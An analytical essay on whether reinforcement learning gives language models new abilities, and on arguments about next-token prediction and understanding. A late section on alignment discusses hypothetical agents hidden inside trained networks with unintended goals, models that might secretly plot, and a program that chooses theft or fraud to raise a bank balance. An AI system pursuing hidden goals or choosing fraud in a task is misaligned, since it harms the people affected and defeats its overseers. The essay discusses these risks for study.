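After reinforcement learning, AlphaGo's network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and the network didn't look ahead at all. The best earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11% against Pachi. Reinforcement learning moved AlphaGo's network from predicting moves towards choosing winning ones, without changing its structure. McGoldrick uses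 chess to draw the same distinction, between a system that predicts a grandmaster's next move and one that chooses the move most likely to win.

For a 2016 Go program, the classification stage took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors and reinforcement learning took one day on 50, or roughly 5% of the processor time for the two stages. This is weak evidence of how current language models divide their training.

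The full program, which added a search through possible moves and a network that estimated who was winning, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Within that search, the imitation network worked better than the stronger reinforcement-learning network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

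Self-play also guarantees a success to learn from, because every game under the rules AlphaGo used has a winner. A language model may fail a hard mathematics problem on every attempt, and then it has no success to learn from.

### One attempt or many

AlphaGo became much stronger after its imitation stage, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or brings out ones they already have. A common test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

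pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise the score for one attempt and lower it for many:

| | Success per attempt, easier problem | Success per attempt, harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the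 same model did after reinforcement learning.

Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems the base model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They concluded that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning comes from the base model and is limited by it. But *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

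With enough attempts, a program typing random tokens would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. Whether an ability was "already there" still depends on how many attempts one allows.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinction breaks down for long problems. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Raising the accuracy per step to 70% raises the probability to 17%. The paper treats 0.24% as practically zero, which is too strong, because a model with that success rate has about a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts. The argument works better with ten steps. The chance of success within 128 attempts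 is then below 0.1% before training and about 97% afterwards, even though the model could already do each step 30% of the time.

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in made-up algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse while the average improved.

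Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new ability. If only new steps count, reinforcement learning brought out what was already there, but it added an ability if solving a ten-step problem in a reasonable number of attempts also counts.

### What pretraining has to supply

If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of the method can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. Pretraining therefore has to make correct answers likely enough for the model to produce some.

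*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made this requirement precise by defining a *coverage profile*. This is the chance that a response drawn from the source of the training data is at least N times rarer in the model's output than in the source, so a low value is good. For example, if a certain proof makes up 10% of the source's responses and 0.1% of the model's, it is 100 times rarer in the model, so it counts toward the profile for N = 50 but not for N = 1,000.

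They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for *Best-of-N*, in which a model writes N responses and a scoring program picks the best. For reinforcement learning, they write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". The training data must also contain good responses to the task.

A low loss guarantees some coverage:

coverage profile ≤ excess loss on the whole response / (log N − 1)

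With an excess loss of 2 nats and N = 1,000, at most 34% of responses are missing. For a response ten times as long, with the same excess loss per token, the limit is 340%, so it no longer restricts how many responses could be missing.

Coverage can be good even when this limit is useless. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of a rare type that doesn't appear in 500 training examples. A model that exactly matches those examples gives that type a probability of zero, so its expected loss is infinite, yet it covers 99.9% of responses. Chen and colleagues proved that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage without the dependence on length that affects the loss. In their experiment with paths through graphs, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the model with the lowest loss isn't always the best one to start reinforcement learning from.

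Controlled experiments on small models support the idea that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on those and on even longer ones, by up to 42%. When the training problems were far too hard, the gains disappeared.

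The models also had to transfer their skills to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning failed if the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but 1% was enough. These results help explain the conflict with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining data cover heavily.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model needs examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), models trained on two operations separately, but never together, scored 0% on tasks that needed both, and reinforcement learning didn't help. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend models' ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts,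 but only if the earlier fine-tuning data had included some two-part problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning generalized to new combinations in Countdown, a number puzzle.

### Longer training and the 2026 evidence

Some researchers replied to Yue and colleagues that longer training does enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports this. Short training mostly taught models to format their answers, while sustained training added a modest improvement in reasoning. But the paper also reports a test on 29 grade-school problems that a small model had started solving after reinforcement learning. The same model before that training solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

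Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with the models they had started from. Each model had a limit on how many tokens it could write, and Yang divided the change in its score into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from giving an answer before reaching the limit.
- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once finished.
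- *Reach* is the gain from problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

When token limits were tight, the trained models did better mostly because they finished more of their answers. On problems where they had done better within 4,000 tokens, the starting models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% when they could write up to 64,000, compared with the trained models' 68% at the tighter limit. When the starting models already had enough room, training mostly made them more reliable. Solving problems that the starting models couldn't solve never added more than 2.1 percentage points, even though the comparison included ProRL v2, from a project on prolonged reinforcement learning.

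Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and the difference remained in just 3.5% of these cases after more attempts or a closer reading. But the starting model in all 20 pairs already reasoned at length, so the study can't show how much reinforcement learning adds to an ordinary base model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from a base model with 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

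Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Most of the gain came from later substitutions, and using the base model's own first choices at those positions recovered only a small part of that gain. The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model. It solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

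This shows that reinforcement learning changed few of the model's decisions, but a few decisions can account for most of the skill. A chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 might win many more games, but that wouldn't mean the player already knew those moves.

Adding a teacher's solutions to the training can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then used ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied solutions that the model couldn't find, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

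The experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable on familiar kinds of problems. It can also extend those skills when the training problems are just within the model's reach. All this evidence comes from fairly small models, and results may differ in the largest training runs.

### Mathematical discoveries in 2026

The strongest models have produced results that nobody had written down. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points make four such pairs if placed at the corners of a unit square, and five if they form two equilateral triangles with unit sides that share a side. For large numbers of points, mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models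 had disproved this. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that have more such pairs than the grid, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of points. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

In July a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, describes the conjecture, which was that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. The determinant measures how the map stretches small areas. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

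Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he found it using Anthropic's language model Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and report that the announcement also credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

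Little is public about how either model was trained, including how much of the computation went into reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes its model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Fable 5 is also a general language model.

These results show that a system built on next-token pretraining can do more than repeat what its text contains. No text contained either answer, and for the unit distances the model proved the opposite of the prevailing view. Recalling text and solving a problem can even give conflicting answers. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that a couple of days after Alpöge's discovery, Claude still answered that nobody had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

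Settling an open problem is more than repetition, even if the models only recombined techniques from their training text. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques. The discoveries don't show which stage of training supplied the ability. To find out, researchers would have to give the corresponding base models the same problems, with a comparable number of attempts.

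## Arguments from the training process to the model's capabilities

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to use language models in their work, defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token. It draws no dismissive conclusion from this definition. Other writers start from the same description and conclude that a language model can't know, mean or understand anything. That conclusion requires further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

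### Sequence prediction and the word "belief"

Some readers attribute to Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, the view that a chatbot is a next-token predictor and nothing more. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he wrote that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected that reading and explained that his argument was about when to use words such as "belief":

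1. A bare language model takes in tokens and returns probabilities. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system.
2. The word "belief" belongs with creatures that act, find things out and change what they do as a result.
3. Therefore it is misleading to speak of a bare model's beliefs.

Shanahan's example is a pot that may or may not contain water. A person can look inside, but a simple chatbot can't. He adds that the word becomes more appropriate as developers give the system images, web pages, the ability to run programs and finally a body. Many current systems have all of these except the body, so his caution applies less to them than to a bare model.

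Nothing in the argument limits which problems a model can solve. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes another passage from the original paper, in which Shanahan called next-token prediction sufficient for solving reasoning problems the model had not seen. Shanahan also regrets writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now prefers "cast as". The difference matters because casting a task as prediction doesn't make it easier. For example, a model that has to predict the prime factors of a large number still has to factor it.

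### What a next-token predictor can ignore

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) makes a dismissive argument in terms close to classifier theory. It describes a pretrained model as a discriminant, a function that scores the possible next tokens, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. Successful training keeps the information in a text that helps predict the next token and discards the rest.
2. The model can therefore treat two sentences as equivalent only if they lead to similar probabilities for the next token.
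3. Having the same meaning is a different relation between sentences.
4. Therefore a pretrained model contains no meaning.

Pretraining can teach a model to distinguish two sentences even when the same words are likely to come next. The next word after "The ferry left at dawn." or "The ferry left at noon." may be "It" or "The", with much the same probabilities. But if the text reaches "the passengers ate" a few words later, "breakfast" is likelier after the first sentence and "lunch" after the second. Pretraining scores that prediction too, and a transformer can look back at "dawn" or "noon" to make it. The argument that training doesn't teach the model to distinguish such sentences depends on there being nothing left to predict once a sentence ends, which is false of the long documents in pretraining data.

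The first premise is also doubtful. Cross-entropy does not penalize a model for keeping extra information, and the experiments on couplets found information about the coming rhyme at the line break, well before the model had to write it.

### Form and meaning

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) By *form* they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. By *meaning* they mean the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. To understand "Open the window!" is to work out from the words what the speaker wants. Their argument is:

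1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language.
2. Text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn that connection.
3. A language model learns from text alone.
4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" illustrates its argument with two people, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

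Bender and Koller's argument is about the training data, not the loss. They apply it to any system that learns only by predicting strings, in whatever order. A network that sorts photographs has the same loss as a language model, but its labels connect words with pictures, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Because the argument depends on this difference between language models and photograph classifiers, it doesn't support the inference that a language model can't understand because it trains like a classifier.

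The second premise is the weakest. In another of their thought experiments, a language model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub and then has to run one. They consider this hopeless because the training data doesn't include the programs' outputs. They acknowledge that the code would include unit tests, which specify the correct output for a given input, but reply that a developer would have to equip the model to recognize them. Next-token prediction may not need that help. If a test specifies that add(2, 3) should return 5, then "5" is a label like every other token in the code, and learning what the function does helps to predict it.

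Bender and Koller answer the objection that enough text might be sufficient by arguing that people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies. This overlooks the possibility that it could learn a general rule. The network that learned modular addition, for example, gave correct answers for pairs of numbers it had never seen. Experiments are needed to find out whether a body of text leads a network to a general rule about bears and sticks.

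Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, distinguish two parts of knowing what words mean. The inferential part is the ability to relate words to each other, as in defining, paraphrasing and drawing conclusions, and text may well be enough for it. The referential part connects words with things, as when someone recognizes a chair or fetches a hammer.

They also describe a possible reply about reference. Many philosophers hold that people can refer to things they have never encountered because they belong to a community whose other members have. A model trained on that community's texts might inherit its connection to those things. But Hilary Putnam's version of this theory requires a speaker to intend to refer to the same kind of thing that others mean by the word, and it is disputed whether a language model can have such an intention. The reply therefore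 shows only that a text-only model might refer to things.

The third premise is no longer true of many systems. Some learn from images as well as text, and reinforcement learning can reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from such additional data.

It is also unclear what their argument shows about capabilities. They discuss translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no examples of translation. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That exception would preserve their conclusion, but it would also mean that showing a system lacks understanding doesn't show that it will translate badly.

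### The redescription fallacy and "just a" arguments

Cal Newport dismissed programs like ChatGPT in The New Yorker, writing that they rely on familiar "pattern-matching, pushed to a radically larger scale". In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use the passage as an example of a "just an X" argument, which moves from showing that a language model is an X to concluding that it is just an X. They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody would infer that he is just a basketball player.

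Millière and Buckner call a similar mistake the *redescription fallacy*. Someone commits it by arguing that a system can't have an ability because a simpler description of its workings doesn't mention that ability. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, and it can still produce harmony. Millière and Buckner add that such an argument can be made valid with evidence that a system of the kind described really is incapable of the task:

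1. A language model predicts next tokens.
2. No system that predicts next tokens can do this task.
3. Therefore a language model can't do it.

The second premise now needs support for each task, and some limited systems provide it. For example, the model that sees only the previous two words cannot, by design, use an earlier pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". For next-token predictors in general, the experiments on rhymes and chess show that the second premise is false for at least some planning and some skilled play.

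Cappelen and Dever consider a different repair, in which the skeptic adds that next-token prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding a question, the skeptic has conceded that the system understands questions, and if it doesn't, the skeptic has assumed the conclusion.

A skeptic can start from facts that both sides accept, such as which words a model writes after which prompts, and try to explain them without mentioning understanding. One such explanation is that the model works like a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now known as Blockhead, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous prepared list. Millière and Buckner suggest taking "a language model is a Blockhead" as the starting hypothesis and collecting evidence against it. The evidence would include how the model handles cases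 missing from its training data and what happens inside it as it does so. We can't tell from the loss and the update whether a model is a Blockhead, because the same training procedure can produce a network that memorizes or one that generalizes.

Cappelen and Dever argue that the skeptics commit a fallacy, but they also make the much stronger claim that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that it understands a question about the capital of France. The fallacy in the "just an X" argument doesn't support this claim, because something can be more than an X without being a cognitive agent.

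### The evolution analogy

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Justaism" for the dismissal of language models as "just" next-token predictors. They reply that evolution favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". Since people can plainly think, a simple objective can produce a complicated system.

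A single counterexample, such as evolution, can refute the claim that simple objectives always produce simple systems, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction will produce what evolution did. Hussain and colleagues list several differences between the two processes. Our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than online text. Together with a complex nervous system and competition for resources, those surroundings may have encouraged intermediate goals that are more useful for thinking.

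Hussain and colleagues reply that a network might acquire useful goals in another way. People wrote the training text for their own purposes, so a network that models those purposes can predict the text better. But modelling a goal is different from having it, since a biographer can explain a general's ambitions without sharing them. Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case for or against thought in language models. They also exclude Bender and Koller from their criticism, because Bender and Koller specify what is missing.

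### Confusing the levels

Alexander's post in Astral Codex Ten develops the analogy by comparing people and language models at several levels:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world and ways of thinking | Probably something similar |
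| Low-level mechanism | Unfamiliar patterns of activity in neurons | Unfamiliar patterns in lists of numbers |

A description of one level can be badly wrong when applied to another. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, although evolution shaped his brain for reproduction.

For language models, he cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. It represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with the expected line length by rotating one curve relative to another. The task is to predict the next token, but nobody could have inferred this method from the loss function.

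Alexander admits that comparing next-token prediction with evolution is slightly off, because the table puts them on different levels. The better match for next-token prediction is learning by predicting sensory input. That comparison depends on predictive coding, a theory of the brain, and Alexander calls the match very close but not exact.

He goes beyond his evidence when he writes that learning produces what looks like "good, normal thinking" in both cases, with arithmetic as an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two parallel paths, which isn't the method schools teach. The levels argument shows that the training objective doesn't describe the model's internal calculations, but it gives no reason to expect them to resemble a person's.

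### Whether later training gives the model a new function

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40, by contrast, was developed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has changed the formula to suit them, so Grzankowski and colleagues still consider it just a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers adjust them to answer questions and give advice.

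The WD-40 example undermines any conclusion about capabilities, though. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that WD-40 is good at lubricating. If it can do that while being "just a water displacer", a model could give excellent advice while being "just a next-token predictor".

The same paper makes a better argument by comparing two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first correctly answers questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but gives poor explanations of how to whisk an egg. Both models do next-token prediction, so that can't explain why the first is good at one task and poor at the other.

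The paper is less convincing when it treats next-token training as a form of reinforcement learning and compares it with natural selection. Selection can favour only what already exists, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses the model has tried. Pretraining doesn't need the model to try a response first, so the comparison fits post-training better.

Piper's column in The Argument also relies on post-training. Piper claims that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes after pretraining, and supports this partly by comparing the base version of GPT-2 with today's chatbots. But GPT-2 is far smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of size and data. Researchers who have compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning have often found that the earlier version could already solve many of the problems, though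 less reliably.

Piper also points out that a chatbot can produce very unlikely text on request, and asks how it could do so if it could only produce the most likely token. This isn't a good objection to the next-token description, because a surprising sentence is a likely continuation of a request for one.

The column's second argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Piper asked Claude for a base model that would run on an ordinary laptop, and had GPT-2 working within five minutes. In another window, Claude was modifying a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found a screenshot of the error message and fixed the problem. One reader replied that Claude had added a feature to a larger project but left subtle bugs, which took so long to find that using Claude saved no time. The two accounts give different impressions of how good the model is, but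 both are evidence about what it can do, whereas a description of the training step isn't.

### Extrapolating from past scaling

The optimistic argument also treats the training process as evidence:

1. The training process has stayed the same while models have grown.
2. Larger models have had lower losses and new abilities.
3. Therefore still larger models will gain the abilities that are missing.

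The first premise contributes very little, so any support for the conclusion has to come from the second. A developer could train ever larger networks on handwritten digits with the same loss and update. The networks would make fewer errors, but they would never learn to write a letter.

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes how the loss of language models depends in an "almost law-like manner" on the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of computation. This is a finding about what happens when developers change these quantities from one model to the next, and nobody could have derived its numbers from the cross-entropy formula alone.

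The three losses that Buchanan and colleagues reported, for models with 110 million to 655 million parameters, show how much an extrapolation depends on such findings. Suppose the gap between the loss and some floor shrinks as a fixed power of the number of parameters. Two possible curves both match the two larger models exactly:

| Assumed floor | Loss at 110 million parameters | Loss at 6.55 billion parameters |
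|---|---|---|
| 2.34 | 3.20 | 2.47 |
| 0 | 3.11 | 2.29 |

The first curve also matches the smallest model's measured loss of 3.20, which is a reason to prefer it. But three measurements are too few to trust either curve far beyond the largest model. The training process is the same under both curves, so knowing it doesn't help us choose between them.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't prove the conclusion, because the average loss is a poor measure of rare skills, and performance on some of the BIG-Bench tasks in Wei's slides didn't improve as models grew. A larger network may also have little to learn a skill from if writers seldom record how they do it.

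A more careful optimist could drop the first premise and argue directly from models' past performance. If models of several sizes have improved steadily on a particular kind of task, and the largest are still improving, we can reasonably expect the next one to do better. This is ordinary inductive evidence, and it can be strong. The argument also allows for changes in the training process, such as the growing use of reinforcement learning, that would make the first premise false.

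### Function approximation and hidden agents

Continuity also comes up in debates about *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers fear that training a network could produce an agent inside it with goals that the developers never chose. In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, the programmer Zack M. Davis (2024) argues that the mathematics gives little reason to expect this by default.

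Davis compares training a network to fitting a straight line through points to minimize the squared error. The finished line doesn't contain the instruction "minimize the squared error", and nobody would expect it to. A neural network is a much more complicated curve, but developers fit it to examples in the same general way, whether it reads handwritten digits or predicts text. On this view, it would be surprising to find an agent hidden in the curve.

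Davis concedes that such an agent is possible, since a function can in principle implement one. He does not conclude that AI is safe, but he thinks it more likely that someone will build a dangerous agent on purpose, with neural networks as components. For instance, a program might search for actions that a network predicts will increase a bank balance. If theft or fraud increases the balance, the program will choose it, even though the network has made the predictions it was trained to make.

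In the comments on Davis's post, the writer Gwern replied that this was the "just" fallacy again, because the points on a line can stand for anything, including computer programs that pursue goals. Gwern parodied the argument by reasoning that a superhuman AI, suitably encoded, is just a position in the decimal digits of pi, and that it must be harmless because a position is an ordinary number and ordinary numbers are harmless.

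Gwern's parody shows that calling a model "only a curve" doesn't rule out its being an agent. Gwern also claims that large language models probably represent goals and methods of optimization, since they can write programs that use them. Even if this is right, the model may not pursue any of those goals, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's plan without planning a murder.

Davis later restated the idea as advice to think about how a model's outputs interpolate the training data, or fill the gaps between examples. But the same examples usually allow many ways of filling the gaps. The modular addition network fitted its training pairs perfectly both when it had only memorized them and after it had learned to add angles. Davis's slogan that "the model is the dataset" leaves out the other factors that determine how a model fills the gaps, which in that experiment included weight decay.

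Another commenter on the post gave two examples of function approximation to show how little the general theory predicts. Computing the parity of a few hidden bits takes only a tiny circuit, but neural networks find it extremely hard to learn from noisy examples. Researchers failed for decades to predict the shapes of proteins, and neural networks learned to do it. Davis suggested in reply that parity may be harder than it sounds, because every wrong bit reverses the answer, and that protein folding may be easier, because evolution solved it. That may be right, but it explains the difference by the two problems, not by the method they share. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* similarly objects that calling deep learning "simply statistics" misses crucial aspects of its success.

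### From digit classifiers to general intelligence

Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, puts image classifiers to the opposite use, arguing that findings about language models needn't hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. Some researchers had argued that language models show no sign of secret plotting and that this is reassuring evidence about AGI. Ruthenis compares this to examining a digit classifier from the 2010s and claiming to have learned which algorithms a language model runs, which he says nobody would do.

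This is sound as a warning, but Ruthenis also claims that language models would remain basically safe even if developers made them a thousand times larger with the same training setup, and that for the same reason they would never make outstanding scientific discoveries. His own example counts against such confidence, because if we can learn so little about a language model from a digit classifier, we may also learn little from today's language models about one a thousand times larger.

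One commenter suggested that the predicted limit could fail because a model that can't plan much in a single pass might still plan by writing out its reasoning, so a system built on it could be very capable. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the prediction, although Ruthenis's standard was inventing a whole new field, and disproving a conjecture is less than that. He later conceded that his post's title may not have been accurate, but kept to his main point about extrapolating from current systems.

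### A test for carrying a conclusion over

A shared training process justifies extending a conclusion from one network to another only if the conclusion follows from what the networks share. An image classifier and a base model share the loss and the update, but their data, architecture, scale and use can all differ. One way to test whether a property follows from the loss and update is to look for two networks that share both, only one of which has the property. The baseball and baking models are such a pair, and so are two copies of a network, one trained on correct labels and the other on random labels. If such a pair exists, the loss and update alone don't determine whether a network has the property.

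Some good arguments, such as the theorem about unseen birthdays, depend on both the loss and a fact about the data. Their conclusions apply only to models for which that fact holds.

The training loss implies that a base model that fits its data well will repeat a common mistake about as often as its training text does. If annotators have labelled 30% of the foxes in a photograph collection as cats, with no pattern to their errors, a classifier minimizes cross-entropy by giving "cat" a probability of 30% for a photograph of a fox. Likewise, if 30% of the texts that begin a certain sentence finish it with a popular misconception, and nothing earlier in them separates careful writers from careless ones, the best prediction gives the misconception a probability of 30%. This argument doesn't apply to a chatbot after reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can reward the correct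 answer however rare it was in the training text.

A second claim, that a language model can't take back a wrong answer because a classifier can't, fails the test. A photo sorter can't take back its answer because people run it once for each picture and then stop, so the limit comes from how it is used. When a program feeds a language model's words back into it, the model can go on to write a correction. How often a particular model detects its mistakes remains to be measured.

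The last example is the optimistic claim that the training that taught language models to pass law exams will also teach them to run a company. Exams have published questions and answers, while the reasons for a business decision often go unrecorded and its results may take years to appear. The claim therefore depends on what the data contain and whether developers can find a suitable reward. Using the same loss in both cases is not evidence for or against it. A supporter of the claim could test models of different sizes on smaller parts of the job, such as managing a shop's stock for a month, and see whether performance keeps improving up to the largest size.
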